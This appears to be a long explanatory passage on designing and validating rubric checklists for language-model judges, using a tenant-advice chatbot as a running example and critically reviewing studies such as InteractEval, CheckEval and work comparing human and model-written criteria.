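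*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free software for scoring with rubrics that gives faults negative weights. The software adds up the weights of the criteria a text meets, divides by the total of the positive weights, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the nine ordinary tenant questions each have a weight of 1 and the threat has a weight of −9, any reply with a threat scores 0.

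The software also lets a judge answer "cannot assess", and the user decides whether to skip such questions, give partial credit or count them as failures. For example, if the judge couldn't assess the question about the court, skipping it would raise the reply's score from 3.5 to 3.9.

Rao and Callison-Burch put each question to the judge separately, so that its rating of one quality is less likely to affect its answer about another. Lee and colleagues asked several questions at once to save money, and noticed no difference in a pilot. Scoring all 1,600 SummEval summaries still cost them about $66 with GPT-4 Turbo. It cost $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with human scores almost as well.

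### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose that five summaries of one news article have these invented scores.

| Summary | Human score | Yes answers out of 9 | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 5 | 3.22 |
| B | 2.33 | 4 | 2.78 |
| C | 3.00 | 6 | 3.67 |
| D | 3.67 | 7 | 4.11 |
| E | 4.33 | 8 | 4.56 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the two scores, ignoring its direction. Here it is 0.67 points.

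*Spearman's rho* compares rankings. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If *d* is the difference between a summary's two ranks and *n* is the number of summaries, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The checklist reverses A and B but otherwise agrees with people, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 0.9.

*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree on the order of each pair of summaries. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here, nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

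If a lenient judge gave every summary one more yes, rho and tau wouldn't change, but the mean absolute error would rise to 1.11. The developer can use rho or tau to check whether the checklist ranks replies as advisers do. If she plans to send every reply below 3 to a person for review, she also needs a low mean absolute error.

Chu and colleagues use *sample-level correlation*, which means calculating the correlation among the summaries of each article and then averaging over the articles:

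$$C = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\rho_i$$

Here *I* is the number of articles and *ρ*ᵢ is the correlation for article *i*. If *ρ*ᵢ is 0.9 for the article above and 0.5 for another, the sample-level correlation is 0.7. Ranking all the summaries together would also raise the correlation if the checklist scores reflected how easy each article is to summarise. The tenant developer can calculate the sample-level correlation in the same way, using several replies to each request. She needs a rule for requests where every reply gets the same checklist score, because the correlation is then undefined.

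### InteractEval on summaries and essays

Chu and colleagues tested InteractEval on two samples, each containing 10% of SummEval and matching its distribution of human scores. They compared it with CheckEval and with G-Eval, a 2023 method in which a language model reasons about a text and then scores it on each dimension. The results below use GPT-4 as the judge model.

| Method | Rho, coherence | Rho, fluency | Rho, consistency | Rho, relevance | Average rho | Average tau | Average error |
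|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.664 | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.483 | 1.47 |
| CheckEval | 0.573 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.570 | 0.620 | 0.493 | 1.00 |
| InteractEval, first sample | 0.649 | 0.799 | 0.783 | 0.626 | 0.714 | 0.680 | 0.79 |
| InteractEval, second sample | 0.660 | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.642 | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.87 |

InteractEval had the highest average correlation in both samples, with its largest leads in fluency and consistency. For relevance, it was barely ahead of G-Eval. UniEval, an older scoring model trained for this kind of task, had a correlation of 0.640 for relevance.

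InteractEval's advantage was larger with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge. It averaged 0.640 and 0.638 in the two samples, compared with 0.435 for CheckEval and 0.366 for G-Eval. A detailed checklist may help a weak judge more because it leaves less for the judge to infer.

Errors varied more between the two samples than correlations did. InteractEval's error for coherence with GPT-4 rose from 0.85 to 1.18 points, although rho hardly changed. A checklist can therefore rank summaries about equally well in two samples and still be much further from the human scores in one.

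The essay test used ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by English learners, with human scores for overall quality and six narrower dimensions. Chu and colleagues again drew two 10% samples. With GPT-4 as judge, InteractEval's average rho was 0.626 and 0.622. G-Eval's was 0.582 both times, and CheckEval's was 0.577 and 0.572. InteractEval was ahead on average, but another method did slightly better on cohesion in each sample.

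With GPT-3.5-Turbo, InteractEval's averages on the essays fell to 0.482 and 0.447, below UniEval's 0.559 and 0.585, so a checklist doesn't always make up for a weak judge.

### Copied baselines and tied scores

InteractEval's lead on summaries is harder to measure than it appears from the table, because Chu and colleagues ran their own system but took the GPT-4 correlations for G-Eval and CheckEval from the 2024 version of Lee and colleagues' paper. They considered the comparison fair since both papers used sample-level correlation.

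Lee and colleagues' 2025 version reports much lower figures. With GPT-4 Turbo, the average rho on SummEval is 0.51 for G-Eval and 0.52 for CheckEval. A different version of GPT-4 could explain some of the drop, but UniEval, which doesn't use GPT-4, also has a rho of only 0.39 there, compared with 0.606 in Chu and colleagues' table. The set of summaries or the method of calculation must therefore matter a good deal. Comparing InteractEval's 0.714 with CheckEval's new 0.52 would be misleading, since nobody knows what InteractEval would have scored under the 2025 conditions.

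The comparison on essays is fairer because Chu and colleagues ran every method themselves. InteractEval leads G-Eval by about 0.04 on essays, half its lead on summaries.

Another problem is that the SummEval samples are small. If 0.714 were an ordinary correlation over 160 summaries, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.78, a range that barely includes G-Eval's figure. Chu and colleagues tested differences between their own checklists for statistical significance, but they report no such test against the baselines.

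Kendall's tau makes the lead look larger still, at about 0.20 over G-Eval, compared with 0.08 for rho. Tied scores may be part of the reason. Suppose that people give five summaries 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, while the checklist gives the first 4.11 and all the others 5. The usual version of tau for tied scores, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_1)(P-T_2)}}$$

where *C* and *D* are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite orders, *P* is the total number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers tied in the human and checklist scores. Three pairs are in the same order and none are reversed, so tau-b is 3/√(6 × 4), or 0.61. Rho, calculated with average ranks for the ties, is also 0.61. In the earlier example without ties, tau was 0.1 below rho.

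InteractEval's averages for rho and tau are about 0.04 apart, while G-Eval's copied averages are 0.15 apart. When Lee and colleagues (2025) had G-Eval give a single score on a 1–5 scale, the gap was 0.05. The gap between rho and tau therefore seems to depend heavily on how a method produces its scores.

The way Chu and colleagues drew their samples could have a similar effect. SummEval has 16 summaries for each of 100 articles. If they drew 160 summaries individually, most articles would have one or two. When an article has only two untied summaries, rho and tau are always equal, at either 1 or −1. Drawing all 16 summaries for each of ten articles would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify which they did.

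The choice of measure can change which method scores higher. Among the checklists built from a single language model's statements, only GPT-4's had a higher average rho than CheckEval. Those from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B all had a higher average tau, though Llama's lead was only 0.002. A developer who compares a checklist with a method that gives finer scores should use rho, or round both sets of scores to the same steps before calculating tau.

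### The missing control

Even if InteractEval clearly outperformed CheckEval, thinking aloud might not be the reason, because InteractEval also used scored samples and let GPT-4 choose the criteria. Its limit of five criteria, which worked best on the same two samples of summaries, could also have raised the correlation.

To isolate the effect of thinking aloud, they would have needed a group that received the same definitions, summaries and scores but was simply asked to list criteria. They did not run this condition with people or models.

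The nearest substitute is the set of checklists built from one model's statements, since all four models received the think-aloud prompt.

| Source of the statements | Average rho | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.635 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.525 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.536 | 0.485 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.521 | 0.495 |

Three of the four single-model checklists score well below the copied averages for G-Eval and CheckEval on rho, so the prompt was not enough to produce a better checklist. Chu and colleagues point out that at least one single-model checklist beat both baselines in nearly every comparison. But the best of four checklists would often do so by chance, even if think-aloud prompts had no effect.

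The results show that the whole system can produce checklists that rank texts much as people do. That may be enough for a developer who only wants a working checklist, but it doesn't show that she needs think-aloud sessions to get one.

### Results with newer judges

Zhou and Tan later ran their versions of both systems under the same conditions. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists, and GPT-5 scored 100 SummEval summaries with each. This table uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

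| Dimension | CheckEval | InteractEval |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Fluency | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.61 |

InteractEval was ahead on three dimensions, but its average lead was only 0.04. CheckEval did better on fluency, which had been one of InteractEval's strongest dimensions in Chu and colleagues' test. Zhou and Tan changed some of the original prompts and describe no new sessions with people, so their comparison tests how the two systems build checklists more than it tests human think-aloud. With only 100 summaries, differences of this size could be due to chance.

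Lee and colleagues measured how much judge models agree with one another, which matters when a developer replaces an old judge. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across 12 models on SummEval, alpha was 0.09 with G-Eval and 0.48 with CheckEval. For the three largest open models, CheckEval reached 0.67, close to the agreement between SummEval's human raters.

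CheckEval's advantage was less reliable on poor texts. For weak chatbot replies, the strict yes/no answers often produced uniformly low scores that didn't separate bad replies from very bad ones. CheckEval's correlation for fluency was also lower on weak summaries, perhaps because the annotators had cared more about general readability than about the grammatical errors in the official definition.

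### When a checklist doesn't help

A checklist is useful only if a judge does better with it than without it. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight judge models in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They used 885 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one, and 250 responses that three experts had scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote checklists for each request using six methods, producing 22,985 questions in total. The judges answered the questions and then gave an overall verdict, so the score wasn't just the share of yes answers.

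Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist when choosing between two responses. When scoring single responses, though, four of the eight did worst with the basic checklist, even compared with having none. No way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a judge gave inconsistent verdicts across ten runs without it. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges compared pairs of responses, but in none when they scored responses singly. Low agreement among the experts may have limited how much any checklist could help with the single scores, since their ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

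They then removed one question at a time and rescored with one of the smallest judges. Among checklists that had moved the judge's scores away from the experts', removing a question brought the scores closer in 41% of cases, usually by a small amount. The 41% isn't the share of bad questions, because random variation in the judge's verdicts makes removing a question with no real effect look helpful about half the time. When the researchers read a sample of the apparently harmful questions, they considered more than 85% usable, and many matched criteria that people had written.

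A model wrote these checklists from the request alone, without a think-aloud session. Each one also covered a single request, unlike the tenant checklist. The study doesn't show how the developer's questions will perform, but it is a good reason for her to include a condition with no checklist in her own test.

### Reliability of individual answers

A good correlation can hide a question that the judge answers badly, so Rao and Callison-Burch measure agreement for each criterion separately. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria. Its total scores ranked the conversations well, with a rho of 0.81, but were too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

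The judge matched the reference answer 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes/no criterion (kappa = 0.64). On the four graded criteria, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one step at least 85% of the time. It recognised 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A developer who looked only at the total would not see that the judge misses most overlong replies.

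A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model more than with people. They also don't prove that yes/no questions are always more reliable, because only one criterion used that format.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 expert-written yes/no criteria to reports from three AI research assistants. They gave the same answer 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53, and ranked the three assistants in the same order. But the same reports from OpenAI's assistant scored 0.62 with Claude as judge and 0.77 with Gemini, a difference equivalent to 0.6 points on the 1–5 scale. The tenant developer therefore shouldn't compare this month's scores with last month's if she has changed the judge.

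Showing a judge some marked examples may help. On 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. On the chatbot conversations, asking Gemini several times and combining its answers raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. Under the same settings, Gemini was 60% accurate, GPT-5.4-nano 51% and Llama 3.1 8B 19%.

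As with sorting statements, Rao and Callison-Burch caution that consistent answers don't prove that a rubric measures what it is meant to.

### Testing the tenant checklist

The developer needs replies that played no part in building the checklist. She could collect 40 new requests from tenants and five replies to each, from different chatbots or versions. Three advisers who weren't in the think-aloud sessions score all 200 replies without thinking aloud. She uses 20 of the requests to adjust the checklist and leaves the other 20 untouched until the end. All five replies to a request must stay in the same half. Otherwise she might adjust a question to suit one reply and then test it on a near-copy.

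She calculates rho within each request and averages the results, for the checklist and for two simpler methods. In one, the same judge model scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 using only the definition. In the other, longer replies get higher scores. If the checklist does no better than length, it probably captures little about advice. She should also correlate each adviser's scores with the average of the other two. If those correlations average 0.60, a checklist with a correlation of 0.55 agrees with the advisers nearly as well as they agree with one another.

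With only a hundred final replies, a rho of 0.70 across all of them could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the checklist's lead over a simpler method is more than luck, she can draw 20 requests at random from the final 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate the lead. If she does this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results show how much the lead depends on which requests are in the set.

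#### Agreement on each question

Before the final test, two advisers and the judge model answer every rubric question for 50 of the replies set aside for adjustments. Comparing the kappas shows what needs repair, as in these invented results.

| Question | Kappa between advisers | Kappa between judge and advisers | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply say where its deadline applies, or ask first? | 0.80 | 0.75 | Keep it |
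| Can a reader follow every sentence without rereading it? | 0.25 | 0.20 | Reword it, since people can't agree either |
| Is the deposit scheme on the attached list? | 0.85 | 0.30 | Check how the judge receives the list, or try another judge |

Kappa won't work for the question about threats if only one or two of the 50 replies contain a threat. The developer can instead write 20 replies with different kinds of threats, some politely worded, and 20 firm but lawful replies. She then counts how many threats the judge misses and how many lawful replies it wrongly fails.

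#### Removing single questions

She can also drop one question at a time and recalculate the correlation. She can reuse the existing answers if the judge answered each question separately. If it answered them all at once, she has to run the judge again without the dropped question, because that question may have influenced its other answers.

Suppose dropping the question about repeated advice raises rho from 0.60 to 0.63, but the random draws give changes from −0.02 to +0.07. The improvement is too uncertain to justify removing the question. Even a clear improvement should only prompt her to look at the question, since the advisers who scored the replies may have overlooked something that matters to tenants. She keeps the threat question whatever happens to rho.

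#### Looking for missing questions

None of these tests can detect a fault that the checklist doesn't cover and the scored replies rarely contain. To find such faults, the developer asks two more advisers, who haven't seen the checklist and so can't be influenced by it, to read 20 varied replies, write down every fault and rate how much harm each could do. An analyst then marks which faults would lead to an unfavourable answer on the checklist. If it covers 18 of 24 serious faults, the other six are candidates for new questions.

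Afterwards, the advisers read the checklist and point out questions they would never use to judge a reply. They should also look at the replies where the checklist and the human scores differ most. Some of these differences will come from a missing criterion, and others from a careless human score.

#### A control for thinking aloud

To learn whether the sessions were worth the trouble, a developer needs the comparison that Chu and colleagues left out. She randomly assigns advisers to three conditions.

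| Condition | What the advisers receive | What she asks them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | The definition of helpfulness | List what matters in a reply |
| Replies and a list | The definition and the sample replies | List what matters in a reply |
| Replies and think-aloud | The definition and the same replies | Say their thoughts as they read and judge |

Comparing the first two conditions shows what seeing the replies adds, and comparing the last two shows what thinking aloud adds. Advisers in every condition should have the same amount of time. If one group that reads the replies sees existing scores, the other must see them too.

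Spoken remarks are easy to recognise, so someone should rewrite all the material as short statements before an analyst sorts it without knowing its source. The rest of the process, including the limit on questions and the judge model, stays the same. The judge model then uses each checklist to score the replies the developer kept for the final test.

One panel per condition isn't enough, because two panels with identical instructions would also produce different checklists. Three panels of four advisers in each condition would require 36 people, and she could still detect only a large effect. With language models, she can run each condition 20 times at little cost, but the result would apply only to think-aloud prompts for models.

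## Whether model statements can replace human ones

The developer's cheapest option is to collect all her statements from language models, without recording any advisers. Whether this would work depends on what she wants from the statements. She may want the criteria that advisers would have given her. She may want a checklist that scores replies as well as theirs would, even if its questions differ. Or she may want a standard she can defend when a tenant asks who decided what a good reply is.

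A model could succeed at one of these and fail at another. Teams of language testers have written rather different scales and still arrived at similar scores. A model's checklist might likewise match advisers' scores while missing a fault that appears in only one reply in a hundred.

### How well the checklists score

Chu and colleagues built checklists for news summaries from five sources of statements: one person, one model, four people, four models, and all eight together. GPT-4 wrote every checklist and answered its questions, so only the source of the statements differed. The one-person and one-model results are each averages over four checklists, one for each person or model.

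They conclude that people's statements work better for coherence and fluency, which concern the summary itself, and that models' statements work better for consistency and relevance, which depend on the original article. They also conclude that combining the two works best. Their significance tests support the first conclusion much less than the second. The table shows the difference in Spearman's rho between two sources as a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error. A positive number means the second source did better, and a number beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

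| Sources compared | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one person | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.91 | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| Four models, four people | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.30 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| One model, four models | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| One person, four people | 0.65 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| One model, all eight | 1.20 | 3.22 | 2.97 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
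| One person, all eight | 0.76 | 2.92 | 3.88 | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| Four models, all eight | 0.67 | 2.23 | 2.58 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Four people, all eight | 0.11 | 1.66 | 2.88 | 1.50 | 0.66 |

None of the differences between people's and models' statements is close to statistically significant. The direction of the differences mostly fits the claim that people and models have different strengths, but on relevance the direction depends on the measure. With Kendall's tau instead of rho, one person's statements did better on relevance than one model's (z = 0.94).

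These results don't show that the two sources are equally good, because the test could easily have missed a useful difference. If the models' checklist has a rho of 0.65, the people's checklist would need a rho of about 0.76 for the difference to be significant with 160 summaries and an ordinary test for two separate correlations. The near-zero average difference between four models and four people is therefore compatible with a real gap of about 0.1 in either direction. To rule out a loss of more than 0.05, a developer would need well over 1,000 texts with this test, but fewer with one that accounts for both checklists being used on the same texts.

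The combined statements did significantly better than four models' statements on fluency and consistency, but significantly better than four people's only on consistency. None of the differences in average z-score is significant, but some of the averages look too low. Each should be close to the mean of the four dimensions, as it is in the first four rows of the table, but in the last four rows it is only about half the mean. If the means are right, the combined statements' average would be significantly higher than a single source's, but still not significantly higher than four people's or four models'.

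The combined set also had eight sources, while the others had four or one, so its advantage could come from the larger number, from mixing people with models, or from both. The discovery formula used earlier to choose the number of judges gives some reason to suspect that mixing helped. If each source has a 0.3 chance of mentioning a criterion, going from one source to four raises the share of criteria found from 30% to 76%, and going from four to eight raises it only to 94%. If only the number of sources mattered, the first increase should have helped more than the second. For consistency it helped much less, with a z-score of 0.39 for going from one model to four and 2.58 for adding four people to those models.

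This is only a hint, because each pooled set seems to have produced a single checklist per dimension. GPT-4 might have written a better or worse one from the same statements on another run, and the tests don't account for that variation. Comparing eight people, eight models, and four of each, with several checklists per set, would separate the effect of mixing people and models from the effect of using more of them.

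Chu and colleagues attribute the models' supposed strength in consistency and relevance to their ability to handle large amounts of text. But in every condition GPT-4 was the judge that compared articles with their summaries. The models that supplied statements only had to read four articles and list things to check, which people can also do without much difficulty.

### Variety among the statements

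Chu and colleagues also had four experts compare the human and model statements. The experts found the human statements about coherence simpler and easier to measure, and those about fluency more specific. However, three of the four had helped produce the human statements, so their preference was close to praise for their own work. The sets were labelled only A and B, but these three would probably have recognised their own remarks.

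The experts' comments on the other dimensions are more convincing because they favoured the models. The experts found the models' consistency statements more detailed, especially about detecting invented facts, and the models' relevance statements closer to the definition. But closeness to the definition isn't always an advantage, because the sessions are meant to find what the definition leaves out.

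The researchers then measured how much the statements in each set resembled one another, in wording and in meaning. The human statements varied more for coherence and fluency, and the models' varied more for consistency and relevance. Across the five conditions, sets with less repeated wording produced checklists that agreed better with human scores. The conditions also differed in size and source, so this pattern doesn't show that variety caused the better agreement.

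They also used a statistical method to sort the statements into five topics, based on which words tended to occur together. Single models' statements, like single experts', clustered in a few topics, while the combined statements were spread most evenly. But the five topics were derived from the combined statements, which gave that set an advantage, and a larger set is also more likely to cover every topic. An even spread isn't necessarily desirable either. If local law matters more to tenants than layout does, a good set may include many more statements about law.

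### Whether models write the same criteria

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the criteria themselves in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help with diet or mathematics. They also used five models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5.

Each person wrote criteria for three requests in either nutrition or mathematics, and each model did so for both fields. In one request, someone trying to control their blood sugar asked whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal was a good choice, and in another, a student asked for a hint about an equation but not the answer. Participants first wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three chatbot replies and revised their criteria or added new ones.

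The people did this in 90-minute interviews. The interviewers defined criteria as rules or guidelines for an answer and asked, for example, what information it should include. Nobody asked them to think aloud, so the study compares criteria people wrote deliberately and can't show what they would have said aloud while reading.

The next table shows the average number of criteria per person or model, before and after they read the replies. Each theme's number is the total for the study's narrower categories within it.

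| Field and theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: accuracy | 9.6, then 7.8 | 8.0, then 4.2 | 14.2, then 9.0 |
| Nutrition: guidance | 12.4, then 10.4 | 8.0, then 5.4 | 11.2, then 13.4 |
| Nutrition: clarity | 0, then 5.0 | 1.4, then 2.4 | 1.2, then 0.6 |
| Nutrition: format | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| Nutrition: tone | 0.4, then 1.0 | 0, then 0.4 | 0.2, then 0.2 |
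| Mathematics: accuracy | 2.8, then 2.4 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 8.6, then 6.4 |
| Mathematics: guidance | 4.2, then 5.0 | 5.2, then 4.6 | 8.0, then 3.6 |
| Mathematics: clarity | 6.6, then 6.8 | 6.6, then 7.0 | 8.2, then 6.2 |
| Mathematics: format | 0, then 1.8 | 1.0, then 1.6 | 0, then 0.8 |
| Mathematics: tone | 0.8, then 1.4 | 0.2, then 0.8 | 1.0, then 0.6 |

In both fields, models wrote more criteria about accuracy than experts did, but the experts' criteria were more specific. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. For the same request, GPT-4o wrote that the reply should include a detailed assessment of the added sugars. A judge model can check the dietitian's numbers against a label, but GPT-4o's criterion doesn't specify what counts as detailed. The dietitian's numbers still need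 review, since another dietitian might set them differently.

One of the narrower categories, criteria about asking the user questions, is especially relevant to the tenant chatbot. The housing adviser's "where does she live?" is an example. Before reading any replies, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 such criteria, for instance about the user's dietary history. The models wrote none, before or after. In mathematics, teachers wrote an average of 0.8 before reading the replies and 1.6 afterwards, compared with none and 0.4 for the models. Szymanski and colleagues found that the models' criteria stayed close to the wording of the request, and that wording rarely shows what information the user left out.

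Lay users wrote more about whether they could use the answer. They wanted plain language, clear headings and food within their budget. The dietitians wrote nothing about clarity or format until they had read the replies, so a developer who consulted only experts, and only in advance, would have missed both.

### Criteria taken from the replies

People and models also reacted to the replies differently. Experts and lay users often added criteria about what was missing or wrong. When a reply suggested diets that one dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion to exclude them. The models' new criteria mostly described features the replies already had. A model used this way can turn a fault into a requirement, because it treats what the replies contain as a sign of what a good reply should contain.

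Some of the new criteria contradicted each other. One from Claude 3.5 Sonnet called for the reply to explain how refined grains relate to the "glycemic index", a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wrote, "Don't provide the term glycemic index." For the student who wanted a hint, GPT-4o's criterion called for a step-by-step breakdown of what to do next, while a teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step. The teacher's criterion seems closer to the student's request.

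A developer who pools human and model statements needs to look for such conflicts before the sorting stage. InteractEval's sorting prompts favour points that come up often, so if four models recommend a full explanation and one teacher recommends a single step, the teacher's criterion could easily disappear. The developer should show both criteria to several teachers and ask which one applies, and when.

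The replies influenced people too. After reading one with a clear layout, a dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods under each recommendation. Szymanski and colleagues found that the three groups' criteria became more alike at this stage. They question how much of this criteria drift was real learning and how much was fitting the criteria to a few examples.

The study is a limited test of whether model statements can replace human ones. The models received one short prompt at each stage and weren't encouraged to reason or be specific, while the interviewers gave people time and asked them what to include. A prompt that asked for numerical thresholds, missing information and possible harms might have produced much better criteria. The models are also more than two years old, and there were only five people in each group. Szymanski and colleagues didn't use any of the criteria to score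 replies, so they can't say whether the experts' greater detail leads to better scores.

### Comparisons with newer models

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested how closely the open model Qwen3-14B can match the human-written rubrics in HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. They measured *precision*, the average similarity of each model criterion to its closest human one, and *recall*, the average similarity of each human criterion to its closest model one.

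A simplified version counts matches as yes or no. Suppose the tenant checklist has ten questions from advisers and a model suggests eight. Six of the model's questions each match a different adviser question, so precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Low recall is the more serious problem for replacement, because it means the model missed things the advisers noticed. Low precision may mean the model added irrelevant questions, but some of the additions could be good ones the advisers missed. The developer also needs to compare two separate panels of advisers, since their criteria wouldn't match perfectly either.

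Without examples, Qwen3-14B's criteria matched the human ones poorly in wording and only moderately in meaning. The match improved when the prompt included rubrics that physicians had written for similar requests. This approach may suit a developer who already has advisers' criteria for deposits and needs some for evictions, but the result doesn't show that she could have started without the advisers.

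Dhole and Agichtein also found that judge models picked a physician's reply over a bad one more often when they had detailed human criteria for that particular request than when they had general criteria or none. However, the researchers made the bad replies by asking a model to follow criteria from unrelated requests. Judges with criteria for the right request would easily spot these, so the test may exaggerate how much detail helps with ordinary bad replies. Qwen3-14B is also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might need less help from human examples.

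A recent experiment at Meta suggests that specific human directions can still help a newer model decide what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model create benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, and revise them over ten rounds. Some runs had no human direction, some had a one-sentence aim, and some had a detailed specification with a list of sources. The researchers then gave the best version from each run to Claude Opus 5, which had not helped create it.

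| Human direction | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own choice | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging authors' replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed | Judging authors' replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

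A lower score means a harder benchmark, and a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered can't distinguish that model from a better one. The detailed directions made the benchmarks on both topics harder for Claude Opus 5. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the detailed condition included selected sources as well as instructions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Creating a benchmark also differs from writing a rubric. But the result fits the comparison of dietitians and models, in which the dietitians' main contribution was also detail.

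### Criteria that favour model-like writing

If a model writes the criteria as well as the outputs, the criteria may reward whatever models already do. Li and colleagues tested this with academic papers. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a good paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote and judged, and each judged the other's work as well.

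When the judges were asked only to pick the better section, they preferred the model's version to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing, so using a judge from another company didn't remove the preference. With rubrics that a model generated for each paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

These early rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model did well by restating material from the whole paper, while the human author lost points for leaving things out on purpose. The tenant checklist could have the same bias. If it gave points for mentioning deadlines, deposit schemes, letters, evidence, mediation and court, a long reply that covered them all would score higher than one that asked which city the tenant lives in and told her the one thing to do today.

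Li and colleagues corrected this by using finished human work as the standard. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for generating rubrics so that the experts' sections would score higher than the models'. On five papers that the researchers had held back from this process, the average human section started 4.2 points below the model's and ended as much as 2.76 points above it. The revised rubrics rewarded selectivity, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

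This method needs no interviews or think-aloud sessions, so it avoids the problem that people can't always explain their judgments. It still depends on people, because it uses sections written by experts as its standard for good writing. It also assumes that the human section is better in every pair. Because it searches for rubrics that favour human work, it could reward signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality. The researchers told the model to avoid "superficial tells", but a test on five papers can't show how well the model did this.

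The researchers then trained a model with the revised rubrics as the reward. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about the work, readers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on papers and 19 of 20 on stories. The researchers themselves made the paper comparisons, judging sections of their own papers. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, where human writing counts as 10. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may still favour their model. The comparisons between models suggest that the rubrics improved the writing, but they don't test whether each criterion is good.

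A smaller test in *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points in the same direction. Its author compared human text with versions that a model had rewritten, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. A model judge preferred it in only 5%. This is one person's taste, but it shows how far a judge's standards can be from those of the person using it.

### Who decides what counts as good

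There is a reasonable case for letting models set the criteria. Models cost little to use, so the developer could ask about hundreds of kinds of request rather than only deposits. Szymanski and colleagues cite a study in which a model was about 720 times as fast as human experts. A model's training also covers legal guides, tenants' complaints and advice from many places, whereas four advisers may share the habits of one office. And a model doesn't get tired halfway through a set of replies.

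Experts don't always agree on a standard either. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked faults in 150 news articles and 100 passages that answered questions. Their yes/no judgments of whether a text was "slop" varied from person to person. A developer who says her rubric reflects expert opinion should therefore be able to say which experts she asked and what she did when they disagreed.

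Cost, coverage and consistency are good reasons to ask models for suggestions, but they don't show whether the suggestions are right. For some criteria, the source hardly matters. Housing law justifies the question about location, regardless of whether an adviser or a model suggested it. Similarly, evidence about how students learn could help settle whether a hint should stop after one step.

Other criteria require choosing between things people value. A blunt reply may save a tenant time but leave her feeling dismissed, while a cautious one may protect her from a mistake but discourage her from claiming money she is owed. No statute specifies how to balance these. Tenants deserve a say because they live with the result, and advisers can draw on what has happened to their clients. A model can describe both sides, but its preference between them depends on its training data and on choices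 its developers made, usually for other purposes.

People's statements arguably deserve more authority than a model's because people can be held accountable for them. An adviser has professional duties, other advisers can challenge her, and tenants can complain about her advice. If a model's criterion causes harm, the developer has to answer for it, so she needs to be able to justify it without appealing to the model. That people know their own reasons is a weaker argument, since the evidence on spoken reasons shows that people can also be confidently wrong about what influenced them.

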